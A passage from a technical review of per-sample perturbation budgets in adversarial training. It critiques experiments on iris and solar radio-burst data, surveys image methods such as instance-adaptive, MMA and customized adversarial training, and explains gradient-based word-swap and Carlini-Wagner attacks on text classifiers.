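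This would undo the guarantee the spheres were meant to provide. Suppose two flowers of different species differ by 0.5 cm in each of the four measurements. Their Euclidean distance is 1 cm, so spheres of radius 0.5 cm around them do not overlap. An FGSM step of 0.5 cm per measurement can then move one flower exactly onto the other while it keeps its old label. The fixed attack with ε = 0.1 also moves a flower 0.2 cm in Euclidean distance, but it came with no claim that the flower would stay within a sphere.

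The table also suggests that the two adaptive attacks did not search the same regions. PGD normally does at least as well as FGSM when both have the same limits, and with the fixed budget it was stronger in five of the six rows and tied in the sixth. With adaptive radii, FGSM was stronger in all six.

Perhaps the PGD program projected each flower back into its sphere while FGSM stepped outside. Or perhaps PGD had too few steps, since 100 steps of 2/255 can move a measurement by at most 0.78, while FGSM can cover any radius in one step. The second explanation would require radii above 0.582, the maximum under the printed growth rule. Either way, part of FGSM's apparent gain would come from how the attacks were programmed rather than from better-chosen budgets.

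### Training on the adaptive examples

In adversarial training, Morgan weighted the losses on the original and altered flowers equally. All three kinds of training with adaptive radii reached an F1 score of 0.9936 on unaltered flowers. With 15 test flowers in each fold, this corresponds to one error among all 150, compared with about four after ordinary training. The thesis text gives the score for ordinary training as 0.9475 instead of the table's 0.9745, which makes the improvement look about three times as large for fixed-budget PGD training and about twice as large for the adaptive kinds.

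Random changes improved results on clean flower data as much as either attack did, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on finding adversarial examples. It may come from showing the network more varied data. However, random changes gave almost no protection against the attacks.

The largest gain in robustness that Morgan reports is under the fixed PGD attack, where the score rises from 0.8680 after ordinary PGD training to 0.9472 after adaptive PGD training. The second score is doubtful because both it and its standard deviation of 0.0642 are identical to the FGSM entry beside it. In every other row, PGD lowers the score by 0.07 to 0.10 more than FGSM does, and Morgan writes that PGD was the more effective attack for all forms of defence. A copying error is therefore more likely than a coincidence. If this row followed the pattern of the others, the correct score would be between about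 0.85 and 0.88.

Without that entry, there is little evidence that adaptive radii improve adversarial training on this dataset. Under the same attack, replacing a fixed training budget with an adaptive one changed the score by between −0.005 and +0.027, a difference of at most four flowers, while the standard deviations ranged from 0.06 to 0.12. Under the strongest attack, adaptive FGSM, fixed-budget PGD training raised the score from 0.7764 to 0.8508, and adaptive PGD training raised it to 0.8679.

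The comparison may also have favoured the adaptive method slightly. An adaptive attack on a test flower needs a radius, and computing it requires the flower's label and its distance to flowers of other species. Morgan describes applying the algorithm to the whole iris dataset. If the training spheres came from the same computation, they stopped short of test flowers of other species, so the training indirectly used the test labels. Fixed-budget training did not use those labels, and neither method would have them for newly collected flowers.

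### Did the altered flowers keep their species?

None of the scores can answer this, because they count every departure from the original label as an error.

Even the fixed budget is questionable for flowers near the boundary. In the standard iris table, one versicolor and one virginica flower are only about 0.22 cm apart. If the measurements stay in centimetres, an FGSM step of 0.1 in the right direction leaves the versicolor flower closer to the virginica one than to its original measurements. Adaptive radii should help most with pairs like this, because the two radii together cannot exceed 0.22 cm. To check whether they help, someone would have to estimate the true species of the altered flowers, and Morgan reports no such check.

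The omission is common. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) found that only six of the 53 studies they reviewed on attacks against tabular models explicitly considered whether the altered input keeps its true label. Kireev and colleagues, in one of the reviewed papers, argue that this requirement can even be counterproductive for tables. They consider an attack a real threat whenever an adversary achieves a goal with a feasible input, even if the correct label changes.

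That argument may hold for fraud, but it does not apply to the iris data. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that these data lack "a well-defined adversarial context", since no attacker has anything to gain. The data can still serve as a simple test bed, but without an attacker's goal to measure success by, an altered flower is informative only if its true species is unchanged.

### Solar radio bursts

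The second experiment used WAVES, a set of 731 spectrograms from the Wind spacecraft, which plot the intensity of radio signals by time and frequency. About a third contain a Type II solar burst, which the model had to find. Another third contain Type III bursts, which are easily mistaken for Type II, and the rest contain only background. Morgan trained the model on 511 spectrograms and tested it on 220. The model was Faster R-CNN, an object detector that draws boxes around the objects it finds, and it was already pretrained on a large set of photographs.

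Morgan attacked the detector with FGSM and PGD, again with ε = 0.1, and with Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), which lowers the detector's confidence in the correct class and raises its confidence in a wrong one. DAG was too slow to use in training.

The F1 score in this experiment counts a predicted box as correct if it overlaps a true box by even one pixel, so it measures how many bursts the detector finds and how many false alarms it raises. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well the boxes match by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. If two boxes of equal size overlap by half, the IoU is one third, but the F1 score still counts the prediction as correct.

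| Training | IoU, no attack | F1, no attack | F1, PGD 0.1 | F1, PGD adaptive | F1, DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.611 | 0.568 | 0.198 | 0.105 | 0.399 |
| FGSM, 0.1 | 0.679 | 0.463 | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.055 |
| FGSM, adaptive | 0.684 | 0.480 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| PGD, 0.1 | 0.681 | 0.421 | 0.391 | 0.359 | 0.378 |
| PGD, adaptive | 0.678 | 0.364 | 0.339 | 0.324 | 0.330 |

Adaptive radii lowered the F1 score more than the standard version of the attack in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Morgan again reports no run with an equal average budget, so the larger drops may come from a larger average budget rather than from adapting the radii. Unscaled FGSM steps would also overshoot the spheres by much more here, because the ratio of step length to radius grows with the square root of the number of features. In an image of 10,000 pixels, the step is 100 times as long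 as the radius.

Training with adaptive PGD produced a worse detector than training with fixed PGD. Its F1 score was lower on clean spectrograms and under all six attacks, including the adaptive ones, which one might expect it to resist best. Detectors trained with fixed or adaptive FGSM had almost no resistance to PGD attacks.

On clean spectrograms, adversarial training lowered the F1 score from 0.568 to between 0.364 and 0.480, while IoU rose from 0.611 to about 0.68. Morgan suggests that the trained detectors missed more bursts but drew more accurate boxes around those they found. This is possible because a detector that finds four of ten bursts and outlines them exactly may score higher on IoU, and lower on F1, than one that finds eight and outlines them loosely.

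Other figures in the thesis suggest that the rise to 0.68 may reflect fewer false alarms on images without bursts, rather than better detection of bursts. For a detector without adversarial training, Morgan gives an IoU of 0.667 over all images but only 0.195 over images with a Type II burst. Since 146 of the 220 test images contain no such burst, those images must have averaged about 0.9. Presumably an image without a burst gets an IoU of 1 when the detector draws no box on it. Under that scoring, a detector that never drew a box would have an IoU of 0.66 over all images.

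A later experiment by Morgan fits this explanation better than it fits Morgan's own. Morgan added adaptive FGSM training to a detector already trained on artificially varied spectrograms. The overall IoU rose from 0.628 to 0.671, but it fell from 0.281 to 0.274 on images with Type II bursts.

It is also uncertain how much adversarial training lowered scores on clean data. The thesis gives two baselines for the ordinary detector. One is an F1 score of 0.568 and an IoU of 0.611, and the other, an average of ten runs reported elsewhere in the thesis, is 0.468 and 0.667. Compared with the ten-run average, FGSM training hardly changed either score, and only PGD training clearly lowered F1. The tables of attacks on WAVES don't include standard deviations, which could help show which baseline is more typical.

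The text and the table also differ on how FGSM training affected the IoU under adaptive PGD. According to the text, it fell from 0.486 to 0.390, but in the table it rose from 0.318 to 0.412.

### A fairer test

The known later uses of the method are by its developers. Morgan included adaptive FGSM training in the final version of the solar detector, where it raised the average F1 score from 0.562 to 0.577. The standard deviation before that step was 0.097, and Morgan did not test a fixed budget for comparison. Others could use the group's software package, *Adaptive Neighbourhoods for the Discovery of Adversarial Examples*, to repeat the iris experiment with better controls.

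A more decisive test would start with artificial data. If the experimenter writes the rule that assigns each point to a class, the true label of every altered point is known. The experimenter could draw 150 training points with four features, compute the radii from those points alone, and compare several ways of setting budgets for them:

- the same ε for every point
- the adaptive radii
- half the distance to the nearest point of another class
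- the adaptive radii, shuffled at random among the points

All four sets of budgets should have the same average Euclidean length, and every attack should scale its steps to stay within them. The shuffled radii are the most useful control because they contain exactly the same budgets as the adaptive version, so any consistent difference between the two must come from matching the budgets to the points.

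For each version, the experimenter would count how many altered points had changed class under the true rule, and how many of the others fooled the model. Adaptive neighbourhoods would pass this test if they produced fewer changed labels than the shuffled radii while finding at least as many valid adversarial examples. The experimenter would then train one model on each version and test all of them on the same valid examples, to see whether the better-placed budgets also make a model more robust. The whole experiment would need to be repeated on many random datasets, because a difference of two or three points in 150 means little.

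No such rule exists for real irises, but a large separate collection of measured flowers could partly replace it. If nearly all the flowers in that collection with measurements similar to the altered flower's belonged to the original species, the altered flower probably would too. Where the species overlap, the four measurements may not determine the species, so the test would have to give a probability instead.

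## Image experiments in which the model sets each budget

Adaptive neighbourhoods fix every radius before training, using only the training data. Other methods adjust each input's budget ε_i during training, based on how the current model responds to that input. Researchers have tested these methods almost entirely on images.

The main aim of these experiments was to recover clean accuracy. In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) noted that adversarial training can lower clean accuracy by 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They attributed this loss to the shared budget, which they considered too large for images near a class boundary and needlessly small for the rest.

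### Trial attacks

Their method, instance adaptive adversarial training, stores a budget for every training image and revises it once per epoch, which is one pass through the training data. On CIFAR-10, with budgets on the brightness scale of 0 to 255, it works as follows:

1. For the first 5 epochs (10 for a larger network), train with a budget of 8 for every image. This is the warm-up.
2. After that, attack each image with PGD at ε_i + γ, where ε_i is the stored budget and γ is 1.9. If the model still outputs the original label, the candidate budget is ε_i + γ.
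3. If the attack succeeds, attack again at ε_i. If the model withstands this attack, the candidate is ε_i.
4. If the second attack also succeeds, the candidate is ε_i − γ. The program does not run a trial at this size.
5. Move the stored budget a tenth of the way towards the candidate: new ε_i = 0.9 · ε_i + 0.1 · candidate.
6. Attack the image with the new budget and train on the result under the original label. If the model misclassifies even the unaltered image, train on the unaltered image instead.

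An image with a stored budget of 8 therefore moves to 8.19, stays at 8, or drops to 7.81. Reducing its budget to zero would take at least 43 epochs of successful attacks, so a few unlucky trials have little effect. The warm-up is necessary because an untrained network's predictions are random, so nearly every trial attack would succeed and the budgets would shrink before the network had learned anything.

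Balaji and colleagues compared this method with ordinary adversarial training at a fixed budget of 8 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes), and a fixed budget of 16 on ImageNet. The robust accuracies below are against PGD with 1,000 steps at those budgets.

| Dataset and network | Clean, fixed | Clean, adaptive | Robust, fixed | Robust, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.20% | 87.26% | 42.36% | 41.16% |
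| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 86.85% | 91.34% | 44.84% | 46.54% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.11% | 63.90% | 19.91% | 17.11% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 59.58% | 68.80% | 25.49% | 24.36% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 50.99% | 62.71% | 35.82% | 22.72% |

With ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, CIFAR-10 clean accuracy rose by about four points and robust accuracy fell by about one. The larger WideResNet improved on both. Its clean accuracy rose by 4.5 points, or by 3.8 if the figure of 90.67% given elsewhere in the paper is correct. Its accuracy against attacks prepared on a separately trained copy of the model was 58.20%, compared with 62.77% for fixed-budget training.

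Smaller budgets can't explain the gain in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, because the average ε_i settled at about 11, above the fixed budget of 8. Balaji and colleagues also trained models with fixed budgets from 1 to 8, and the adaptive models had a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than any of them. This is a stronger control than Morgan's iris experiment had. Part of the gain could still come from how the methods treat images that the model already misclassifies. The adaptive method leaves these images unperturbed, while ordinary adversarial training perturbs them too, and Balaji and colleagues report no run that tests this exemption alone.

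The ImageNet result is weaker evidence for adaptive budgets. Compared with the fixed-budget model, the adaptive model had 12 points higher clean accuracy and 13 points lower robust accuracy at a budget of 16. It was more accurate against smaller attacks, with 61.52% to 50.89% at a budget of 4 and 54.63% to 49.11% at 8, but less accurate at 12, with 39.90% to 44.71%. A model trained with a smaller fixed budget would probably show the same pattern, and the comparison doesn't include one. The attacks were also easier to resist than those on CIFAR-10, since each had to produce one randomly chosen wrong class.

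### Three other rules

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, set the budget equal to the model's margin at x_i, which is the length of the shortest change that makes the model wrong:

ε_i = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which the model misclassifies x_i + δ

Their method, max-margin training, lowers the loss at that point, which pushes the model's boundary away from x_i. Overall, it minimises

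Σ max(0, d_max − ε_i) over correctly classified inputs + β · Σ ordinary loss over misclassified inputs

An input whose margin exceeds d_max adds nothing to the first sum, so training concentrates on inputs with small margins. β sets the weight on the misclassified inputs.

Finding the shortest change that alters the model's answer is intractable. The program instead runs PGD at a starting budget, then uses binary search along the direction PGD found to locate the point where the answer changes. A shorter change may exist in another direction, so the estimated margin can be too large.

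Ding and colleagues reported that max-margin training matched the best models trained with carefully chosen fixed budgets. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (Fakorede, Atsague and Tian, 2024) later reported a less favourable comparison, using a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Max-margin training scored 57.12% under PGD with 20 steps, compared with 56.12% for ordinary adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks, max-margin training scored 44.52% and ordinary adversarial training 51.92%.

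Customized adversarial training aims for the same margin but approaches it from below. Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *CAT*, start every budget at zero and apply this rule at each update:

ε_i ← ε_i + η if an attack at ε_i + η fails; otherwise ε_i stays the same

Here η is a small constant, and a preset maximum limits every budget. The same attack also supplies the training example, so the method adds almost no computation. However, the budget never shrinks, even if the model withstands an attack early in training and later loses that resistance.

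Cheng and colleagues also soften the label. If an attack moves an example onto the boundary between two classes, they argue, a good classifier should give each class a probability of 0.5. They therefore train on

ỹ_i = (1 − c · ε_i) · y_i + c · ε_i · u

where y_i gives all the probability to the original class, u is a random set of class probabilities, and c controls the amount of softening. The argument is sound for a point on the true boundary, but the formula softens labels in proportion to the size of the budget. The images that the model finds easiest have the largest budgets and so get the most doubtful labels. An ambiguous image with a tiny budget keeps almost full confidence in its original label.

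In 2020, Cheng and colleagues reported 73% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255, compared with 58.6% for the best earlier model, and 93.48% clean accuracy. The high robust score is probably due in good part to the choice of attack. They observe that models trained with softened labels tend to resist PGD better than they resist the Carlini-Wagner attack, and four years later *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* presented almost the same score as an advance.

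The method has been used at least once outside images. *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* (2024) applies it to radio signals, where the classifier has to recognise how a transmitter encoded data in a wave. The true label is the encoding the transmitter used, so interference added afterwards cannot change it. Large perturbations can still make the signal unreadable, and the paper keeps the softened labels because such perturbations make the class uncertain.

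Fakorede and colleagues do without trial attacks. They take the probability that the model gives to the correct class, subtract the highest probability it gives to any other class, and call the result m_i. The budget is

ε_i = (8/255) · exp(α · m_i)

With the paper's setting of α = 0.58, the budget runs from 4.5/255 for an image the model confidently misclassifies to 14.3/255 for one it confidently gets right. The WideResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 51.92% to 54.16%, and clean accuracy from 86.21% to 86.82%. The new schedule may have contributed to these gains, because the model trained for 80 epochs at a budget of 4/255 before the individual budgets took effect.

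A second version replaces m_i with a measure of how far the other classes' probabilities lie from that of the correct class. This measure is never negative, so no budget falls below 8/255. Oddly, with ten classes and α = 0.62, an image that the model confidently misclassifies gets a larger budget (9.7/255) than one on which the model is completely undecided (8/255). The results were still almost the same, at 54.08% under AutoAttack.

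Neither version is meant to keep labels correct. Fakorede and colleagues enlarge the budget for easy images because small changes to them barely raise the loss. Their largest budgets come close to 16/255, which can be enough to make a photograph look like something else.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers adapt perturbations mainly to stabilise fast adversarial training, which saves computation by using one attack step instead of many. Fast training can lead to catastrophic overfitting, where a model still resists one-step attacks but its accuracy under PGD, a multi-step attack, falls to almost zero within a few epochs.

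*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) ranks images by the model's confidence and uses the rank to set budgets around 8/255. It also adjusts the training labels according to the budget and whether the model misclassified the altered image. Because the ranking is relative, some images always come last, even in a dataset where every image is far from a class boundary. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 method by Zhao and colleagues that chooses a step size for each image by comparing the attack's random starting noise with the direction of the gradient.

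SORA uses one step-size limit for a whole batch, so it does not set per-sample budgets. It estimates how sharply the loss surface bends and takes shorter steps where a long one might overshoot. On CIFAR-10 it almost always used the longest permitted step, so adapting the step made little difference. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, it adjusted the step constantly and reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.90% for a competing method that relies on random noise.

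Teymourian and colleagues also show why a trial attack has to be strong. After catastrophic overfitting, a model trained with one-step attacks of 8/255 can classify most images correctly after a one-step change of 6/255, yet fail on many after a change of only 2/255 in the same direction. A one-step trial at 6/255 would then raise the budget of an image that the model misclassifies after a much smaller change. The trials in instance adaptive training use ten steps, which makes this less likely, but a PGD attack can fail even when a successful change exists.

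### Small budgets for difficult images

Balaji and colleagues found that images with small budgets tended to be visually ambiguous. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by their average loss under attack over a whole training run, from 0 for the hardest to 1 for the easiest. They then ran instance adaptive training and found a correlation of 0.844 between an image's rank and its budget, so harder images tended to receive smaller budgets. Most of the hardest images they display are ambiguous or mislabelled.

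The correlation is partly built in, because successful attacks on an image both raise its loss under attack and shrink its budget. Difficulty is at least not specific to one network. The difficulty ranks from ResNet-18 and a larger WideResNet differed by only about 0.03 on average, compared with the 0.375 that Liu and colleagues give for unrelated rankings. But both networks learned from the same images and labels, so they may have made the same mistakes.

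Small budgets for difficult images seem to help training. When Liu and colleagues trained only on the 10,000 hardest images, robust accuracy on the test set stayed near the 10% that guessing would achieve. With the 10,000 easiest, it did not decline late in training as it usually does. In their run on the full training set, instance adaptive training also largely avoided that decline. It may have helped by putting fewer wrong labels into the training data, or simply by giving the network fewer images that it could not learn. Adding difficult images still improved the results when training stopped early.

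Letting the model set the budgets helps when a label is wrong. Under the half-distance rule, one mislabelled flower reduces the budgets of its correctly labelled neighbours. A model that has learned from those neighbours will tend to predict the mislabelled flower's true class. Because that prediction counts as an error, the flower's own budget stays small, while its neighbours' budgets can stay large.

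### What a changed answer means

Instance adaptive and customized training use trial attacks to set each budget, and treat a changed prediction as a sign that the budget is too large. But, as with robustness scores, a changed prediction may mean either that the perturbation fooled the model or that it changed the true label, and an unchanged prediction is just as ambiguous.

| | True label unchanged | True label changed |
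|---|---|---|
| **Model's answer changes** | Valid adversarial example; limiting the budget is a mistake | Limiting the budget is right |
| **Model's answer stays the same** | Raising the budget is right | Raising the budget is a mistake |

The mistake in the top left deprives the model of the training examples it most needs. A weak model is easy to fool, so its budgets shrink, and it then trains less on the changes that fool it. Balaji and colleagues saw this effect when they left out the warm-up. On CIFAR-100, including the warm-up raised the WideResNet's robust accuracy from 13.71% to 24.36% and lowered its clean accuracy from 75.48% to 68.80%. Both runs used the same images and true labels, but differed in how much the model had learned before its predictions began to set the budgets.

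The mistake in the bottom right can reinforce itself. Training at ε_i trains the model to give the same answer within that distance, so the next attack, at ε_i + γ, is more likely to fail, and the budget rises again. On the relabelled MNIST digits, the output of the network trained at 0.3 never matched the human readers' labels. A rule that treats unchanged answers as safe would have raised the budget wherever the network kept the old label.

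Failed attacks are even less informative when the model has memorised its training images. Cheng and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with fixed budgets of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and then attacked it at 0.01. It withstood the attack on more than 99% of training images, but on only 66% to 70% of test images. The trial attacks that set budgets use training images, so they mostly measure how well the model has learned those images. Max-margin and customized training cap the budgets, but whoever chooses the cap has to decide how large a change to allow for every image at once, which is the problem that per-sample budgets were supposed to solve.

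The process is not completely circular, because correctly labelled inputs from other classes constrain the model's boundary. Where such inputs are sparse, they constrain it only loosely. Suppose petal length alone determined the species, with a true boundary at 5.0 cm, and the nearest training flowers on either side measured 4.5 cm and 6.0 cm. Wherever the model's boundary falls between them, the two margins add up to 1.5 cm. If d_max is 0.75 cm, only a boundary at 5.25 cm brings the max-margin penalty for both flowers to zero. The budget of the 4.5 cm flower then extends 0.25 cm into the other species' range. The half-distance rule gives the same budgets without training a model.

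Balaji and colleagues could check their perturbed photographs by eye. They display images with small budgets that turn into another class at 8 or more but keep their class at the budget the method chose, and images with large budgets that keep their class at 16. This evidence is useful, but it consists of selected examples judged by the researchers themselves, with no count of failures and no outside readers. Loan records and flower measurements can't be checked by eye in this way.

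Radii computed from the training data avoid this circularity. They don't change when the model makes a mistake, and a user can inspect them before training starts. Their weakness is the distance measure, because two photographs of the same cat can differ more, pixel by pixel, than photographs of a cat and a dog against similar backgrounds. A trained network has learned to ignore many such differences, so its margin may be the better guide to where a class ends in photographs. The iris measurements are all in centimetres, so a given difference means the same thing throughout the table, and a network trained on 135 flowers has had little chance to learn anything beyond those distances. Radii from the data are the safer choice for irises, although nobody has confirmed this by comparing both kinds of budget against known true labels.

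### Do the classes overlap at 8/255?

Balaji and colleagues also claim that at a budget of 8, the regions around CIFAR-10 images of different classes overlap. If so, no classifier could meet the goal of adversarial training, however long it trained.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* contradicts this for the images in the dataset, because the separations it measured are too large for such regions to overlap. It also proves that if inputs of different classes always lie at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is accurate and robust within a radius of r. One such classifier gives every point the label of the nearest input that could really occur. A change smaller than r leaves an input less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the label stays correct.

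As evidence on the other side, Balaji and colleagues report that a CIFAR-10 training image of a bird has images of deer within a budget of 8, none of them in the training set. The measured separations don't rule this out, since they cover only images in the dataset. Neither the separations nor the bird example settles the matter for all possible images. The smallest distance in a sample can shrink but not grow as images are added, so the true separation may be smaller than the measured one. A panel of readers also might not agree that the altered bird has become a deer, although some constructed images do mislead people, as in the 2024 human-alignment study.

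The separations weaken the explanation that Balaji and colleagues give for lost clean accuracy. They say that a model forced to answer "bird" throughout the region will misclassify nearby deer at test time. This would lower a test score noticeably only if the test set contained many real deer within 8/255 of training birds, and with separations this large, such pairs must be very rare. A more likely cause is that robust classifiers that generalise well are hard to learn, as *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues. If that is right, adaptive budgets improve clean accuracy mostly by making the training task easier, and the improvement is not evidence that the original regions overlapped.

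Also, only some datasets have widely separated classes. Teymourian and colleagues report shorter distances between classes in the medical datasets PathMNIST and TissueMNIST than in CIFAR-10. In loan tables, identical records can have different outcomes, so the proof guarantees no robust radius.

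## Applying gradient attacks to text

The budgets in the earlier sections limit changes to numbers that can vary continuously, such as pixel values and petal lengths. A text is a sequence of words, which cannot vary continuously. A neural network first turns the words into numbers, and gradient attacks on text work on those numbers.

### Between two words

The simplest numerical form of a word is a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the word itself and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues note that gradient attacks borrowed from image research turn such vectors into invalid sequences of characters or words. Most networks convert the one-hot vector into an embedding, a much shorter list of numbers that the network learns. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings.

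Researchers usually compare two embeddings u and v by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖₂ · ‖v‖₂)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. For vectors of length 1, cosine similarity and L2 distance determine each other, because ‖u − v‖₂² = 2 − 2 · cos(u, v). A similarity of 0.8 then corresponds to a distance of about 0.63.

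Words with very similar embeddings don't always have similar meanings. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) points out that the nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, are "pricey", "cheaper" and "costly". "Cheaper" means nearly the opposite of "expensive", but people use both words in the same kinds of sentences about prices.

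Suppose a classifier correctly labels "The soup was good" as positive, and each word's embedding has two numbers, with "good" at (1.0, 1.0), "nice" at (1.2, 1.3) and "bad" at (0.4, 0.6). If lowering both numbers for "good" raises the loss, FGSM with ε = 0.2 moves it to (0.8, 0.8). FGSM also moves the other words in the sentence, but assume each remains closest to its original embedding. No word has the embedding (0.8, 0.8), so the attacker can either keep the vector or replace it with a word.

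If the attacker feeds the vector directly into the network, the answer may change to "negative". However, there is no sentence to read, so there is no true label in the ordinary sense. An attacker who can only submit text cannot use the result.

Replacing the vector with the nearest word produces a sentence. The point (0.8, 0.8) is 0.28 from "good" and 0.45 from "bad", so it turns back into "good" and the sentence is unchanged. With ε = 0.4, the vector lands on (0.6, 0.6), where "bad" is nearest, and the sentence becomes "The soup was bad", so a model that answers "negative" is correct. "Nice" would have preserved the label and is closer to "good" than "bad" is (0.36 compared with 0.72), but the gradient points away from it.

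Real embeddings have far more dimensions, and the nearest word may be far from the perturbed vector. In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) tried to make a news summarisation program produce particular words. They first optimised the vectors freely and looked up the nearest words only at the end, but this attack failed on all 100 texts.

### From FGSM to word swaps

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, kept FGSM's idea of following signs but moved only between real words. They attacked a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, using 128 numbers per word and a dictionary of 10,000 words. The program works as follows:

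1. Choose a word in the review.
2. For each of the 128 numbers in its embedding, find out whether raising or lowering it would reduce the probability of the current class.
3. Search the dictionary for the word whose embedding differs from the original in the directions that best match those signs.
4. Put that word into the review, and repeat with other words until the classification changes.

The program changed an average of 9.18 words per review, about 13% of the average length of 71.06 words, and the network then misclassified all 2,000 training reviews. It had classified them all correctly before the changes but scored only 78.21% on test reviews, so it had evidently memorised much of its training set.

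One review began "I wouldn't rent this one". The attack replaced "I" with "Excellent", and the network classified the review as positive. A reader would probably still take it as negative, so the true label is unchanged, but the sentence is no longer grammatical. Papernot and colleagues left preserving grammar and meaning for future work.

Their search has no counterpart to ε because it compares only signs, so the replacement can lie at any distance from the original word. In the soup example, it would choose "bad", the only listed word whose numbers are both lower than those of "good".

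Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use the size of the gradient as well as its sign. If x_a and x_b are the one-hot entries for the current word a and a possible replacement b, the estimated increase in loss from the swap is

∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

In a network with embeddings, this equals (e_b − e_a) · g, where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding. If g is (−1, −1) in the soup example, the estimate is 1.0 for "bad" and −0.5 for "nice", so this method picks "bad" too. One gradient calculation is enough to score every possible swap at every position. The estimate treats the loss as linear, which is less reliable for a jump to another word than for a small change to a pixel.

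HotFlip mainly changes characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues used it to attack a news classifier and let it change up to 10% of a story's characters. It needed 4.18% on average. They permitted a change only if the result was not another word in the vocabulary, so "mood" could become "mooP" but not "moon". The 10% limit is a per-sample budget, but it depends only on the length of the text, so a story of 200 characters gets up to 20 changes and one of 1,000 characters gets up to 100.

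Swapping whole words in film reviews required more rules to preserve the meaning. The original word and its replacement had to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and be the same part of speech. The attack could not replace very common words such as "the", or swap one form of a word for another. Under these rules it produced only 41 successful examples, 2% of the reviews that the model had classified correctly. Some of these worked by making a negative review more positive in one place. For example, the model changed its answer when "terrific" replaced "good" in a sentence that went on to condemn the film.

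*OutFlip* (2021) also builds on this word swap, with a similarity threshold and a part-of-speech rule, but uses it to generate sentences outside the categories that a system knows. These sentences are meant to help the system recognise requests it was not designed for. The constraints, not the gradient alone, therefore determine whether a swap keeps the label, changes it or leaves no suitable label.

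### The Carlini-Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD start from a budget and look for a harmful change within it. The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looks for the smallest change that succeeds. For an input x and a chosen wrong class t, its L2 version minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

Z_i is the logit for class i, the network's raw score before conversion to probabilities. The function f measures how far the logit for class t is below the highest logit among the other classes. If t's logit is 2 and the highest other logit is 5, f is 3. With κ = 0, f falls to zero once t has the highest logit and goes no lower. After that, only the first term can still fall, so the search shrinks the change while keeping t's logit the highest. A positive κ requires t's logit to exceed the others by at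 least κ, which makes the network more confident in the wrong answer.

Carlini and Wagner use logits because a confident network's probabilities hardly change near the original input. A search based on probabilities would need an enormous c to get started, and that c would be much too large once the probabilities began to change.

The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to succeeding relative to keeping the change small. On MNIST digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while with c above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary. The attack therefore uses binary search to find the smallest c that works for each image. In the comparison of different versions of f, each search had 20 rounds of 10,000 gradient steps, or 200,000 steps per image, compared with one step for FGSM.

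The altered pixels also have to stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them can stall the search, because a pixel that has gone far beyond the limit no longer responds to small adjustments. The attack avoids this by searching over a new variable w:

x + δ = ½ · (tanh(w) + 1)

The function tanh takes any number and returns one between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side gives a legal pixel value whatever w is.

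Finally, the program rounds each pixel to one of the 256 brightness levels in an image file. The attack's changes are so small that rounding can undo the attack. If it does, a further search adjusts one pixel at a time until the attack works again, and this never failed in the experiments. Rounding moves a pixel by at most half a level, but rounding an embedding to the nearest word can move it further than the attack did, as in the soup example.

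The attack has no ε, so a per-sample budget can only act as an acceptance test after the attack finishes. If a flower's adaptive radius is 0.4 cm, the program accepts the altered flower when the smallest successful change the attack finds is 0.3 cm and rejects it when that change is 0.5 cm. The distance is already L2, so it needs no rescaling, unlike the FGSM steps in the iris experiment.

An acceptance test has an advantage when labels may change, because the attack can make a smaller change, which is less likely to turn the flower into another species. FGSM with a radius of 0.4 cm always uses the full budget, while the Carlini-Wagner attack stops at 0.3 cm if that is enough. But a rejection doesn't prove that the model is safe within 0.4 cm, because the search may have missed a shorter change. A rejection also leaves adversarial training without an altered version of that flower, so the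 program would have to use the original or try another attack.

### The margin term in text

Attacks on text have kept the margin term f and replaced most of the rest. When any wrong answer will do, the term becomes

max( Z_y(x′) − max over k ≠ y of Z_k(x′), −κ )

where y is the correct class.

Seq2Sick attacks programs that summarise or translate, so the model chooses a word at each position in its output instead of choosing one class. One version of the attack adds up a margin term for every position and tries to make every output word differ from the original. Its paper uses the symbol ε for the required lead, which corresponds to κ here and is not a perturbation budget. The full objective is

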